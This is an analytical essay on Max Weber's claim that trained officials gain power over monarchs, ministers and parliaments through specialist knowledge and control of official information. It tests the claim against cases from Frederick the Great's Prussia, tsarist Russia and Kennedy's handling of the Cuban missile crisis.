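# Max Weber on how officials' knowledge and secrecy give them power over their political masters

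## Weber's official, his political master and the Germany he wrote about

Max Weber (1864–1920), a German sociologist trained in law and economics, held that trained officials tend to dominate the politicians they are supposed to serve, because they know more about the matter to be decided and can withhold some of that knowledge. A minister or a king may have an undisputed right to give orders and still depend on his subordinates to learn which orders are possible, what they would cost, and whether anyone carried out the last ones. Weber meant this as a general claim about modern states, but he also had in mind the German Empire of his lifetime, and much of what he wrote about officials was part of his dispute with its government.

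Weber used "official" to mean a trained, salaried, permanent administrator who works by rules and files within a hierarchy. The political master is whoever has the formal right to direct such people, whether a monarch, a minister, an elected president, a parliament or the voters. Weber called the master a "dilettante" in relation to the specialist, meaning an amateur in the matter at hand, however able otherwise. A brilliant general, for example, is a dilettante when discussing tax with a tax inspector.

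### What Weber meant by bureaucracy

Weber used "bureaucracy" as a neutral technical term. As the political theorist David Beetham points out in *Max Weber and the Theory of Modern Politics*, he gave it two meanings, a narrow one for the administration of the state and a wide one for the same kind of administration anywhere, including private firms and voluntary associations. Both meanings describe an ideal type, a deliberately exaggerated model with which to compare real organisations. In this model, rules divide the work into fixed jurisdictions, giving each office its own duties and limited powers of command. The offices form a hierarchy in which the higher supervise the lower. Officials conduct business through written files, which stay in the office when the person who wrote them leaves. The staff have specialist training, work full time for a salary and a pension, normally make a career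 of it, and do not own their posts. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, add that bureaucracy is impersonal and meritocratic, meaning that it applies the same rules to everyone and appoints people for their competence.

Weber thought bureaucracy the most efficient form of administration yet devised, and he compared its advantage over older forms to that of machine production over handwork. It is quicker, more exact and more continuous than government by local notables who do the work on the side. It is not always cheaper for the treasury, which has to pay salaries. Weber noted that leaving local administration and the lower courts to the landlords of eastern Prussia had been the cheapest arrangement for the state in cash terms. Bureaucracy advanced most slowly where an older system already worked well, as in England with its unpaid gentry.

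Weber argued that a bureaucracy, once complete, is among the hardest social structures to destroy. An official cannot leave it because his livelihood and standing depend on it. The governed cannot replace it because chaos follows if the trained staff stop work, and nobody outside can improvise a substitute. Weber rejected the anarchist idea, which he associated with followers of Mikhail Bakunin, that burning the files would end the domination. He thought people would go on following the accustomed rules without them. He also concluded that the apparatus will work for almost anyone who gets control of the top, which fits awkwardly with his warnings about officials' power. An invading army can replace the heads of the departments and everything below them will run as before, and France had kept essentially the same apparatus through every change of regime since Napoleon.

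Weber rejected the idea that officials rule because nobody can do without them. If being indispensable conferred power, he argued, then slaves should have ruled wherever they did the necessary work and free men thought labour shameful. He left open whether the power of officials was growing in every modern state, but he held that the power of a fully developed bureaucracy is always very great and under normal conditions overwhelming. He based this claim on the gap in knowledge between the expert and the dilettante. In his view, any political master is an amateur compared with the trained official, whether that master is a people with referendums and the right to remove officials, a parliament that can bring down a government, an aristocratic council that picks its own members, an elected president, or a hereditary monarch with or without a constitution.

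Few people would dispute that modern states need officials. Weber's more interesting claim is that this need gives officials power over the person at the top. The need alone does not explain that power, which Weber attributes to officials' knowledge, protected by secrecy.

### The texts and their dates

Weber made the argument at length in the chapter on bureaucracy in *Economy and Society*, the unfinished work that his widow, Marianne Weber, published in 1921–22. The chapter is hard to date from its contents. One sentence discusses November 1918, when the Prussian ministers and the highest officials of the Empire deserted Wilhelm II. Weber argues that this was an exception, because a monarch can usually replace an awkward official with one of the many waiting for promotion. That sentence makes the chapter look as if it was written after Germany's defeat.

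Most of the text is older than that. *Max Webers Herrschaftssoziologie* (Hanke 2005), an account of the critical edition by the volume's editor, dates this version of Weber's sociology of domination to the years before the First World War. The general editors of that edition, Weber's *Wirtschaft und Gesellschaft* (2005), place the older manuscripts between 1909 and the middle of 1914, when the outbreak of war interrupted the work. Somebody must therefore have added the sentence later, possibly Weber, who returned to the pre-war manuscripts in 1919 as the basis for a rewrite, or the first editors, who Hanke reports made additions of their own. The general editors do not list the bureaucracy chapter among the surviving manuscripts, so there is no handwriting to check. The dating matters much more to the argument than who wrote the sentence, because it shows that Weber had the theory before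 the war and did not build it afterwards to explain why Germany lost.

The second text is "Parliament and Government in Germany under a New Political Order". Weber first published it as five articles in the *Frankfurter Zeitung*, a liberal newspaper, between April and June 1917, and then as an expanded book in 1918. In the preface, which is included in the English edition of his *Political Writings*, he blamed the delay on the usual technical difficulties of printing, which his modern editors read as a euphemism for trouble with the censor. The articles had criticised the Kaiser's interventions in politics. Weber said that the work had nothing new to tell a constitutional expert and did not claim the authority of a science. This description is fair, though perhaps too modest. Chazel (2014), in *Les Ecrits politiques de Max Weber*, argues that the polemic rests on the analysis of bureaucracy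 in Weber's earlier sociology, and the two do fit closely, even sharing examples.

The third text is a short, much tighter version of Weber's sociology of domination, which he rewrote in 1919–20 and which was in press when he died in June 1920. In it he summed up the idea by writing that bureaucratic administration means domination through knowledge. This is the best-known version of the idea but the least informative, because it leaves out what kind of knowledge he meant and who is dominated.

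### Germany after Bismarck

The German Empire, founded in 1871 under Otto von Bismarck, had an elected parliament, the Reichstag, which voted on laws and budgets but did not choose the government. The emperor, who was also king of Prussia, appointed the chancellor, who could stay in office without a majority as long as the emperor wanted him. Prussia, by far the largest member state, elected its own parliament under a voting system that weighted votes by the taxes people paid. This system directly prompted Weber's journalism. *Max Weber et la démocratisation des institutions politiques de l'Allemagne* records that on 19 March 1917 he wrote to the editors of the *Frankfurter Zeitung* that the fight against it had to go on the agenda.

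Weber blamed Bismarck for the weakness of parliament. He argued that between 1867 and 1878 Bismarck had as his partner the National Liberals, a party rich in political talent and very easy to work with. Its leaders admired Bismarck, knew his limits, and hoped that after him parliament would have a real share in decisions and attract able people. Bismarck did not want this and deliberately made parliament and its politicians powerless. The result became visible in 1890, when Wilhelm II forced him out. According to Weber, the ministers who owed their careers to Bismarck stayed in office and simply accepted a new superior, and none of the major parties that had followed him even asked why he had gone.

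Weber told the same story in the bureaucracy chapter to show how little a well-drilled bureaucracy depends on who leads it. Bismarck had spent years getting rid of every independent minister, and was surprised to find that the dependent ones could do without him too. The two readings support each other. A master who wants obedient subordinates, and removes anyone with a political following of his own, gets people who will obey the next master just as readily, and leaves nobody fit to succeed him.

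Wilhelm II stepped into the gap, wanting to govern in person. Weber did not think any modern monarch could. He thought a king was bound to be an amateur in administration, except possibly in military affairs, and that his sporadic attempts to assert himself either came to nothing or had erratic effects. Beetham quotes Weber's description of the resulting monarch, who "imagines it is he who is ruling" while in fact he provides a screen for officials, who enjoy power without being controlled or held responsible.

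Weber's favourite evidence was foreign policy. He went through a series of the Kaiser's public interventions, from the 1896 telegram congratulating President Kruger of the Transvaal on repelling a British raid to the 1908 interview in the *Daily Telegraph*, and argued that they had helped to unite much of the world against Germany. Members of the government tolerated these statements and in some cases prompted them. None of them weighed the consequences in advance and took responsibility, and none resigned when a statement backfired. Beetham relates that Weber had already said in a speech of 1909 that America, France and Britain had done better abroad with partly corrupt officials than Germany had with morally impeccable ones.

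The Kaiser's blunders are weaker evidence about the power of officials' knowledge than Weber's readers sometimes assume. They show that nobody answered for policy, but not that officials steered an ignorant master by what they told him, and stronger advisers might have kept him quiet. Weber's other example, Georg Michaelis, has a similar weakness. Michaelis, a career administrator, became chancellor in the summer of 1917, just after Weber's articles appeared, and lasted until November. Weber granted that he was an official of rare abilities, said that he had failed utterly to give political leadership, and treated the failure as a kind of practical proof of the articles. But Weber himself observed that a political and military dictatorship had replaced normal government in every belligerent country. A civilian with a few months in office under those conditions might have failed whatever his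 training.

### Two senses of rule by officials

In one sense Weber thought that officials rule everywhere and always will. Weber (1996), in *Panowanie urzędników a przywództwo polityczne*, a Polish translation of part of "Parliament and Government", argues that real rule is exercised through daily administration, not through parliamentary speeches or royal pronouncements, and so is unavoidably in the hands of officials. He included soldiers among these officials, because the modern senior officer directs even his battles from a desk. A citizen who wants a permit, a pension or a school place deals with an official under any regime.

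The other sense, the one Weber attacked, is *Beamtenherrschaft*, or rule by officials, who set policy as well as carrying it out. Beetham insists on keeping the two senses apart, and describes two ways officials can come to rule. The state may openly appoint civil servants to head the ministries, or a politician may head a ministry but be too weak to direct it, so that his officials in effect decide for him. Germany and Russia were formally monarchies but were ruled by officials. Weber considered them severe cases of a general tendency, which any state would follow to the extent that nothing was strong enough to prevent it.

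Weber accepted that officials exist to run things, but objected to their choosing the ends. His objection applied with or without a king. Many sincere democrats in wartime Germany despised parliament as a nest of careerists and believed that good administration was all the people needed. Weber asked them which organ would control the officials if there were no parliament, and thought that the question had no answer. In a large state, he wrote, democracy without parliamentary power ends in pure rule by officials, and replaces parliamentary cliques with smaller and better hidden ones. He allowed an exception where the people elect the head of government directly, as in the United States, although even there parliament kept some power. A monarch could not control officials in parliament's place. He was as much an amateur as any deputy, had to stay out of the party struggle in which deputies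 learn to weigh words, and lacked the right, which a parliament could have, to question experts and witnesses under oath.

This rests on a division of labour between the official and the politician. The official gives advice and objects if he thinks a policy is mistaken, but if he is overruled, he carries it out as conscientiously as if it were his own. The politician fights publicly for a goal, wins allies for it, and takes personal responsibility for it, which includes resigning if he cannot achieve something he considers essential.

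The official and the politician differ in what each is answerable for, and in the habits that grow out of that. Weber dismissed as naive the idea that officials do routine work while their superiors do all the thinking. Beetham gives Weber's example of strikes during the war. German officials looked up the rule, found that one did not negotiate with strikers, and announced it, whatever that did to the workers' loyalty. The British government asked how to keep the workers behind the war and looked for a compromise. Weber did not want officials in charge of political questions because their training taught them to handle such questions by the rules.

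Weber thought that officials had purposes of their own, although they generally believed they were neutral instruments. They took pride in standing above the parties and looked down on members of parliament as vain talkers. The Prussian service drew its recruits almost entirely from conservative circles, and its idea of the national interest was reliably conservative. Weber thought its appeals to "reason of state" reflected a sure instinct for preserving the officials' own power. In his account, officials' superior knowledge was a problem for their political masters because officials did not simply want what those masters would have wanted with full information.

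The same officials who make such poor politicians are remarkably successful at enlarging their power. Beetham resolves this apparent contradiction by looking at where each contest takes place. Officials fail in the open struggle for support, in which a person must defend a policy in his own name and may lose his career over it. They win inside the office, where nobody has to take public responsibility and the side that knows the business has the advantage.

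## Specialist knowledge: why the master becomes a dilettante

In "Parliament and Government" Weber divided the knowledge behind officials' power into two kinds. The first is specialist knowledge (*Fachwissen*), which is technical and comes from training that people outside the office can also have. The second is knowledge of the facts of particular cases, which reach only those inside. An otherwise capable ruler is an amateur beside his officials because he lacks the first kind.

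### How the gap opens

In *From Max Weber*, an English selection that includes the bureaucracy chapter, Weber (1946) described how rulers who had once occasionally consulted a few trusted men came to need experts continuously as administration grew harder. The work then passes to people who have trained for it and taken examinations in it. Weber thought this system had developed mainly in Germany, and saw it advancing in England, in the United States through civil service reform, and in China, where an expert examination had replaced a very different older one.

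The master goes through none of this. A king inherits his position and a politician wins his by fighting for votes and allies, so neither has to show that he understands tariffs or drainage. Democracies deliberately widen the gap. Weber observed that they prefer short terms, recall and candidates who need no special expertise, partly because they fear that officials with diplomas will become a privileged caste.

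The gap in knowledge makes it hard for a minister to judge his officials' advice, a problem Weber mostly left his readers to work out. Suppose a minister wants to abolish a tax, and his senior official replies that the treasury cannot replace the revenue before the spring. This may be true, but an official who disliked the policy might also say it. To tell whether it is true, the minister would have to understand the subject about as well as the official does, and then he would hardly need the advice. He can overrule the objection and risk a serious shortfall, or accept it and perhaps give up the policy for nothing. If he overrules it, the same officials carry out the order. They can change its details or let it lapse, and give further technical reasons that he cannot assess either.

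Weber's claim covered every kind of master, because legal powers over officials do not give a master specialist knowledge. Referendums, the removal of officials and votes of no confidence are only powers to approve, reject or dismiss. Weber thought voters could choose a president tolerably well but usually chose badly for middling posts that demand training. His evidence was that American federal judges, whom the president nominated, were far abler and more honest than judges whom voters elected, because the president and his party had to answer for bad appointments. But federal judges also had life tenure and more prestige, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of how judges were chosen.

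Parliaments do little better. The parties in the Reichstag had their own experts, and Weber admired one of them, the liberal Eugen Richter, who could trace the war minister's spending down to the last canteen. Officials in that ministry found Richter annoying but often told Weber they admired his ability. Weber thought Richter was probably the last deputy who could examine spending this closely, and that it was a matter of luck whether a parliament had such people. Richter is a difficult case for the claim that every master is a dilettante, since an outsider who works hard enough can evidently learn a field, but he learned only one and a parliament has to make decisions in all of them.

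### Frederick the Great and serfdom

Weber's most striking example is Frederick the Great, who ruled Prussia from 1740 to 1786 and liked to appear all-knowing. According to Weber, all of Frederick's scornful decrees abolishing serfdom failed because officials ignored them as the passing ideas of a dilettante.

"Serfdom" is a loose word for these peasants' condition. Clark (2007) points out in *Iron Kingdom*, a history of Prussia, that the landlords did not own them. But many could not leave the estate without the lord's permission, owed him unpaid labour several days a week, and were subject to his court.

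Frederick failed to abolish serfdom. The Prussian law code of 1794, in the extracts printed as *The Legal Status of Subject Villagers in Prussia*, still tied villagers to the estate and required them to get the lord's consent to marry, which he could refuse only on lawful grounds. *The Prussian October Edict of 1807* did not end serfdom throughout the kingdom until Martinmas (11 November) 1810.

The reason for the failure is less clear. On 23 May 1763 Frederick ordered an end to all serfdom in royal, noble and town villages, "absolutely and without the slightest argument". Mehring writes in *Absolutism and Revolution in Germany* that five weeks later the estates of Lower Pomerania, which spoke for the landowners, warned the king in a memorandum that freed peasants could not pay for their farms, livestock and tools. Nobody would let them keep these for nothing, the estates said, so they would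 leave, emptying the province and depriving the army of men. Frederick backed down. Mehring, a Marxist historian who disliked both sides, thought the threat silly, since the landlords had no right to the farms and no use for them without peasants. He thought Frederick retreated because the nobles ran the army and administered justice in the courts, which left the king with nobody to enforce the order.

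In this account the landowners openly opposed the decree and the king gave in. No official quietly ignored it. Frederick may well have been a dilettante about farm tenure. The memorandum was the kind of technical warning that a dilettante finds hard to judge, but it came from the nobility, not from his administration.

Other evidence supports Weber better. In his 1755 *Memorandum to the Administration of Electoral Brandenburg on the Landlord-Peasant Relationship*, Frederick II rebuked the Kurmark Chamber, the board that administered much of Brandenburg, for letting nobles in the Prignitz district take over peasant farms, which edicts already forbade. He ordered the Chamber to resettle the farms with peasants and to dismiss negligent councillors after a brief inquiry. Here officials had let the king's orders lapse, but their motive seems to have had little to do with his ignorance. He accused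 some councillors of freeing their own lands from haulage duties and shifting the burden on to others, including the Crown's peasants.

In the introduction to the essay collection *Friedrich der Große und die Mark Brandenburg*, Göse (2012) reports that nearly every contributor found a gap, sometimes a large one, between what Frederick ordered and what happened. The gap existed even in civil and military appointments, which historians had thought he controlled particularly closely. Göse attributes this to networks of friendship, kinship and favour, and adds that the king several times gave way to the nobility.

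Frederick was also less helpless than Weber made him sound. *Two ages of seigneurial economy in Brandenburg-Prussia* argues that landlords could not freely dominate either the villagers or the rulers, and that the eighteenth-century state limited what they could take from the villages, so many hired wage labourers instead. Clark writes that from 1747–8 the landlords' courts had to employ university-trained judges certified by the government, and that reforms by the justice minister, Samuel von Cocceji, made appeals faster and cheaper. In many of the cases historians have studied closely, the royal court in Berlin was willing to support villagers or restrain their lords. Frederick seems to have got further by putting trained lawyers between landlord and peasant than by ordering abolition, so specialists extended his power here as well as limiting it.

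The royal domains, the Crown's own estates, would be the fairest test of Weber's version, because no noble landlord had a right to object there. Mehring quotes the economist Wilhelm Roscher's judgement that Frederick's efforts achieved almost nothing even on these estates. He also relates that Frederick, two weeks before he died, was still asking an official in Königsberg whether the domain peasants could be freed. According to the October Edict, they were already free by 1807. The lack of progress under Frederick may point to obstruction inside the administration, although Mehring thought that the king's concern for his revenue and recruits also held him back.

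Weber was right that the orders failed, but his explanation accounts for at most a small part of the failure. Officials who owned land, or whose relatives did, had reasons to resist the king however much he knew about farming.

### Absolute and constitutional monarchs

Weber used Frederick to support his claim that an absolute monarch is in a sense weaker against his officials than any other head of state. No parliament can obstruct him, but he depends on the officials for all his information. A constitutional king hears public criticism of the administration and can use it to check what the experts tell him. If he agrees with an important section of society, he often influences the administration more than an absolute king could.

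In Weber's account, the Russian tsar under the old regime seldom achieved anything lasting that displeased his bureaucracy. His ministries intrigued against one another constantly and bombarded him with long memoranda. Weber thought this rivalry left the tsar helpless, even though it gave each ministry a reason to expose the others' mistakes, because he could not judge between conflicting expert opinions.

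But Weber did not explain why public criticism should help a constitutional king, who is just as much a dilettante. A likely explanation is that people who know the subject can reply to the officials in public, and a minister who expects a reply has reason to be careful about what he claims.

Frederick's reign suggests that absolute rule has another weakness, because people tell a feared master less. Clark relates that in September 1766 Erhard Ursinus, a senior finance official, criticised the subsidies for velvet and silk manufacture in a memorandum, since the products were worse and much more expensive than foreign ones. Ursinus was imprisoned for a year in the fortress at Spandau. It had come out that he was taking bribes from businessmen, so it is hard to say how far he was punished for his candour. Eight years later Johann Rembert Roden, the head of the Supreme Accounts Office, taught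 the heir to the throne how the state's finances worked, but gave the excise only a few sentences in his written report. Mehring supposed that Roden had Ursinus in mind.

Weber thought a king could be weak even under a constitution. Constitutional government brought in a prime minister, who handled all business before it reached the king, and this left the king largely under the prime minister's guidance. Wilhelm II fought this arrangement in his quarrel with Bismarck, but soon had to accept it even though he got rid of Bismarck. A constitutional king without support in parliament was also powerless against officials. By contrast, Weber credited Frederick's father, an absolute king, with very considerable influence over the administration, which he exercised by writing decisions in the margins of reports after consulting his own servants. These cases suggest that a monarch's power over officials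 depends on having advice from outside the departments, which a constitution makes more likely but does not guarantee.

### Why being needed is not enough

Weber also used his comparison with slaves, who were indispensable but did not rule, to answer those socialists of his time who measured workers' power by how much the economy depended on their labour.

The comparison with slaves shows that being needed is not sufficient for power. It may still matter for officials, who can resign, whereas owners held slaves down by force. Superior knowledge is not sufficient either. A king is as much a dilettante before an astronomer as before a treasury official, but the astronomer has no power over him because he can govern without astronomy. The argument seems to require both conditions, along with some difference between what the officials want and what the master wants. Both conditions hold for officials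 because a minister depends on work that he cannot judge, whereas a slave owner could usually see whether someone had ploughed the field.

Weber claimed that the power of a fully developed bureaucracy is normally "overtowering", as his translators put it. A few sentences earlier, he had declined to say whether bureaucratic power is growing everywhere. The two statements are compatible, because the first is about how much power a bureaucracy has and the second is about whether that power is increasing. Whether it was increasing depended partly on forces outside the administration. Weber listed parliaments, local assemblies, occupational associations, lay representatives and outside experts, all of which seemed to work against the officials, and he put off the question of whether they really did.

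Weber's claim about the level of officials' power describes an ideal type. Sager and Rosser warn that many readers mistake this model for a description of actual bureaucracy or a recommendation. A real administration may be half developed or badly recruited, or may face a strong parliament, and we can't tell from the model how much power it will then have. This reading saves Weber from contradiction but makes his claim harder to test. If officials dominate "under normal conditions", a defender can call any case in which the master wins abnormal, unless someone has defined normal conditions beforehand. Weber named some limits but never fully specified those conditions.

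### Where the officials' advantage stops

A monarch can replace officials, and those who live on their salaries cannot easily risk losing their posts. Weber concluded that recruiting officials from families without property strengthens the ruler. Officials with private means could risk obstructing him, and so could officials from a class whose support he thought he needed. The "canal rebels" were an example of the second group. They were conservative officials who sat in the Prussian parliament and helped to vote down the Kaiser's canal bill in 1899. Weber thought only officials with backing from such a class could block a monarch completely and permanently. This explains Frederick's difficulties better than the dilettante argument does, because he relied on the landowning nobility to run his army, and some of the councillors who failed him were landowners themselves.

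The threat of dismissal works best against open defiance. It works much less well against slanted advice, because the master has to notice the slant before he can punish it, and any replacement he appoints will also know more than he does.

Weber's other limit concerns private economic interests, which he thought were the only ones that knew their field better than officials did. An official who gets a statistic wrong loses no money by it, while a businessman who miscalculates does, and may lose the firm. Firms can also hide their books more safely than authorities can hide their files. As a result, the state's economic measures often have effects that nobody in government intended, or interest groups who know the field better make them ineffective.

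Clark describes a Prussian salt scheme that fits this well. In 1783 Frederick asked his minister Friedrich Anton von Heinitz to find a new product for saltworks that had lost their markets in Saxony. Heinitz settled on blocks of salt for cattle to lick. The first ovens collapsed during firing. An owner spending his own money might have stopped there, but Heinitz found a larger subsidy for better ovens. In 1786 he persuaded the minister for Silesia to order 8,000 hundredweight, but the next year that minister refused to renew the order because the salt was poor and far too expensive.

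However, a firm's losses mainly help it learn about its own business, and Clark gives counterexamples. The state promoted ironworks in Upper Silesia whose workforce and output grew by 500 per cent between 1780 and 1800. It also set up a wool industry at Luckenwalde, south of Berlin, where there had been almost no industry. Clark argues that no merchant would have thought of settling craftsmen there. Officials there could act on an opportunity that no existing firm had a reason to look for.

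Weber's point about business complicates his idea of expertise. In the rest of the argument, superior knowledge comes from training, but a manufacturer needs no diploma and knows more about business than the trained official because his own mistakes cost him money. An official who knows far more than his minister can therefore still be an amateur when he deals with a manufacturer.

### Means and goals

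Weber thought that the permanent undersecretary, the senior career official in a ministry, always knows more about its business than the minister does. He thought this was as true in England as in Germany, and in many cases even when the minister is a former specialist official. Weber wrote that this was how things ought to be, because nobody can understand the technical means to a political goal without specialist training. But he objected when the official, purely as a specialist, also settled the goal, because choosing it was "not a matter of expertise".

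An engineer's training lets him work out where a canal can run and what it will cost, but it does not help him decide whether cheaper freight for industry is worth the harm to landowners who fear cheap imported grain. Weber assigns that decision to politicians because it involves a conflict between groups.

The line between means and goals is hard to maintain in practice, as Weber partly admitted. He remarked that any question, however technical and however low in the hierarchy, can become politically important. An official can also change a goal, without claiming any right to set it, by advising that it cannot be achieved. The Pomeranian landowners deterred Frederick by predicting what abolition would do, and a ministry can deter its minister by estimating the costs. A minister who doubts the estimate can ask another specialist to check the reasoning, but the specialist may be unable to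 check the figures if they are in the ministry's files.

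## Official information: facts that only the office holds

Weber used the term *Dienstwissen*, or official information, for officials' inside knowledge of facts, as distinct from their specialist knowledge. An engineer who has retired from the state railway still has the specialist knowledge to calculate what load a bridge will bear. But he does not know when anyone last inspected a particular bridge, or what they found, because the reports go to the office he has left. A new clerk in that office has this official information and can read every report, but cannot tell from them whether the bridge is safe.

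If a minister hires the retired engineer to check his officials' estimate, the engineer can find mistakes in the arithmetic, and sometimes a number so unlikely that it must be wrong, but he can't consult a report that nobody has shown him and may not know that it exists. He could inspect one bridge himself, but not a whole railway. Outsiders cannot collect some facts, because only the state can compel people to fill in a census form or declare their income.

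Official information is in one respect a weaker basis for power than training, because outsiders can acquire it quickly. An engineer's training takes years, but the office loses its advantage as soon as somebody copies a table or hands over a file. Officials therefore have a particular reason to guard their files.

### Figures that only the state collects

Weber's main example was the reform of voting rights, a frequent issue in both Prussia and Russia at the time. Beetham reports that Weber thought officials were in an impregnable position because only they held the census statistics. They could draft a law that would produce the parliament they wanted and present it as the result of objective calculation. Weber thought the Prussian statistical bureau was especially skilled at this. He sarcastically described its aim as letting in few deputies from the Catholic Centre Party and the left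 liberals, and "for God's sake no social democrats".

Suppose 10,000 men vote in a district, 6,000 for the Social Democrats and 4,000 for the Conservatives, and a reform gives a second vote to men above a certain income. If the threshold is 900 marks a year, 2,000 Social Democrats and 3,000 Conservatives qualify, and the Social Democrats win by 8,000 votes to 7,000. If it is 1,500 marks, only 400 Social Democrats and 2,600 Conservatives qualify, and the Conservatives win by 6,600 to 6,400. A minister could defend either threshold as a fair reward for thrift. The calculation is easy, but a deputy could not foresee that the choice of threshold decides the seat unless he knew how incomes were distributed among each party's voters.

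The Prussian case is better evidence of officials' power over parliament than over ministers. The ministers presumably wanted a conservative majority as much as the statisticians did, so the figures may have deceived nobody at the top of the government. But the deputies and voters could not check them. Beetham is also relaying Weber's own account of the bureau, which is stronger evidence of what Weber believed it could do than of any particular law it designed.

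Russia's 1906 elections to the Duma, the new national parliament, tested how far this kind of planning can succeed. According to Beetham, who summarises Weber's articles on the subject, the government rigged the elections by excluding whole groups and reducing the weight of others. The police harassed the campaign in the countryside. The voters still returned an almost entirely hostile Duma, in which the liberal Constitutional Democrats were the main force. The Social Democrats had boycotted the election, so their supporters mostly voted for the liberals as the next best choice. Weber explained the result by an alliance of townspeople, peasants and some landowners against the administration. Officials could use a census to find out who owned land, but it could not tell them that peasants and townspeople would vote together.

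Officials had a similar advantage in trade policy, because the administration had a monopoly on production statistics. Suppose a ministry tells parliament that the iron industry will collapse without a higher tariff. To dispute this, a deputy needs to know how much iron the country makes and imports. Weber also believed that businessmen understood their own field better than officials did, which is consistent with the monopoly if each manufacturer knows his own works but only the state adds up the returns from all of them. A trade association that collected figures from its members could partly break the monopoly, though its members would have their own reasons for wanting a tariff.

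Publishing statistics does not necessarily help either. Weber wrote in the bureaucracy chapter that Prussia generally published only figures that could not harm the officials' intentions. A reader of these tables would then have accurate numbers but still get a misleading picture.

### Who passes the papers to the ruler

Officials gain further power by deciding which papers reach the ruler and in what form. Until October 1905 each Russian ministry answered directly to the tsar, and no first minister coordinated them. Weber agreed with the French writer Anatole Leroy-Beaulieu that the ministries were "satrapies", after the provinces of ancient Persia, whose governors were largely independent. According to Beetham, Weber thought the ministries' disputes by memorandum benefited the tsar's subjects, because ministries that obstructed one another were less successful at oppressing the population.

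The reform of October 1905 put the ministries under a single council, which from then on settled their differences before any question reached the tsar. Weber thought that this strengthened the officials at the tsar's expense, although he also thought that the ministries' rival papers had left the tsar helpless before the reform. When two ministries quarrelled, the tsar at least knew that a question was open, and he could delay or back the minister he trusted more. Under the council, he might never learn that anyone had disagreed.

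A prime minister who sees all business before the king does has the same advantage, and he can use it without lying. He can hold a paper back until the decision is urgent, or shorten it to a page that leaves out the objections. Weber thought that a monarch could have a steady influence only by talking regularly with the heads of the departments, and that the prime minister had to plan and direct these conversations, which left the king still dependent on him.

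But a ruler can dismiss the official who selects his papers. Count Vitte, whose ministry had to carry out the October promises, lost office in 1906. Beetham relates that the government needed his ministry until it had obtained a large foreign loan, and then promptly replaced it with conservative officials. After such a dismissal, a ruler who cannot read everything still needs someone else to select the papers.

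### Kennedy and the air strike on Cuba

On 14 October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy was strongly attracted to a quick air strike that would destroy the missiles and little else. By 21 October he had settled on a naval blockade as the first step. He later said he had not really given up the air strike until that morning, when his generals told him they could not promise to destroy every missile.

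The American political scientist Graham Allison turned this into a well-known example of how organisations limit their leaders' choices. In his first version, from the late 1960s, the Air Force never seriously examined the small strike and instead adapted existing plans for a massive attack. Its planners ruled out anything smaller because they classed the missiles as "mobile", so some might have moved before the bombers arrived. Civilian experts studied the question in the second week of the crisis and found that moving and reassembling a missile took six days. Allison concluded that the generals' estimate had been false and that Kennedy had given up an option he really had.

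If Allison was right, this is an excellent example of Weber's point. Kennedy had supreme command of the armed forces and, as early as August, had ordered a study of options that included a pinpoint attack. But he depended on estimates based on the military's own trials and planning rules. The planners counted the points they had to hit, used practice runs to work out how many aircraft each point required, and aimed for a 90 per cent chance of destroying the target. Going much above 90 per cent would have taken disproportionately more aircraft. The planners also refused to send pilots in without first attacking the air defences, which made every version of the strike larger. A retired bomber pilot would have understood these methods but would not have had the trial results.

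The records of the meeting on 21 October complicate Allison's account. According to Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), General Walter Sweeney, who had planned the strike, wanted about 100 sorties (single flights by single aircraft) against the air defences and about 250 against the missile launchers. Adding the Soviet fighters and bombers on the island would bring the total to 500. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the best they could offer was to destroy 90 per cent of the known missiles. But the Americans had located only about 30 of the 48 missiles they believed were in Cuba. A strike that destroyed 27 of those 30 would have left 21, including 18 that the Americans had not located and could not have found by studying how long a missile takes to move.

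The CIA director's record of the same meeting uses the number differently. McCone (1962), in *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense*, wrote that Taylor and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, could not guarantee that a strike would destroy all the missiles, and "indicated a 90 per cent probability". A 90 per cent chance of destroying every target is very different from destroying 90 per cent of them. If each of 32 launchers had a separate 90 per cent chance of being hit, the chance of hitting all 32 would be 0.9 to the power of 32, or about 3 per cent. There is no sign that Kennedy confused the two, but a president easily could, even if everyone in the room was honest.

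Allison qualified this account when he revised his book, *Essence of Decision*, with the historian Philip Zelikow in 1999. They cut the time needed to move a missile from six days to perhaps 48 hours. They also attributed the second week's optimism partly to new low-level flights, which located the targets more exactly. On 25 October McNamara told Kennedy that a few aircraft would soon have a fair chance of destroying the missiles. By then the Americans had better facts as well as better analysis, so the later estimate does not prove that the earlier one was wrong when the generals gave it.

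Other scholars have criticised the theory behind the story. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the logic of Allison's three models of government decisions and concluded that they needed substantial reformulation. The historian Barton Bernstein, reviewing the 1999 edition in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, objected that in some important places the models served as substitutes for evidence, as Holland (2012) reports in *The Cuban Missile Crisis, According to Harvard*. The early version of the air strike story seems open to this objection. Allison wrote it decades before the Kennedy Library released most of its recordings of the crisis meetings, and he explained the plan largely by what an air force could be expected to want.

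Some of Kennedy's reasons for avoiding a strike did not depend on the Air Force's figures. His brother Robert, the attorney general, compared a strike to Pearl Harbor and feared that it could lead to nuclear war. Taylor, Sweeney and McNamara all told him that air strikes would inevitably lead to an invasion. It is fair to say that Kennedy could not check the military estimates and that they influenced him, but the claim that a false estimate deprived him of a workable option is much weaker.

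### Manipulation and honest error

Some of Kennedy's advisers later suspected that the Air Force had refused to offer him a small strike because it wanted to push him into an invasion. The Joint Chiefs did dislike small strikes. According to the University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, they agreed that day that they would rather do nothing than attack only the medium-range missiles. On 20 October they opposed the blockade and wanted to hit all the offensive weapons and their defences.

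But the 90 per cent figure helped to persuade Kennedy not to strike at all, so if it was a manoeuvre, it was a bad one. The generals also used it among themselves. The State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21* record that Taylor asked his colleagues that afternoon about the chances of hitting the known targets, and that the Air Force chief, Curtis LeMay, answered "90 percent". Taylor had earlier been tempted to overstate the chances. The department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 20* record that he planned to tell Kennedy they had "every reasonable chance" of hitting all the missiles. These are only notes, which somebody made in 1976 from transcripts that have apparently not survived, but they suggest that the generals gave an honest estimate despite their strong preferences.

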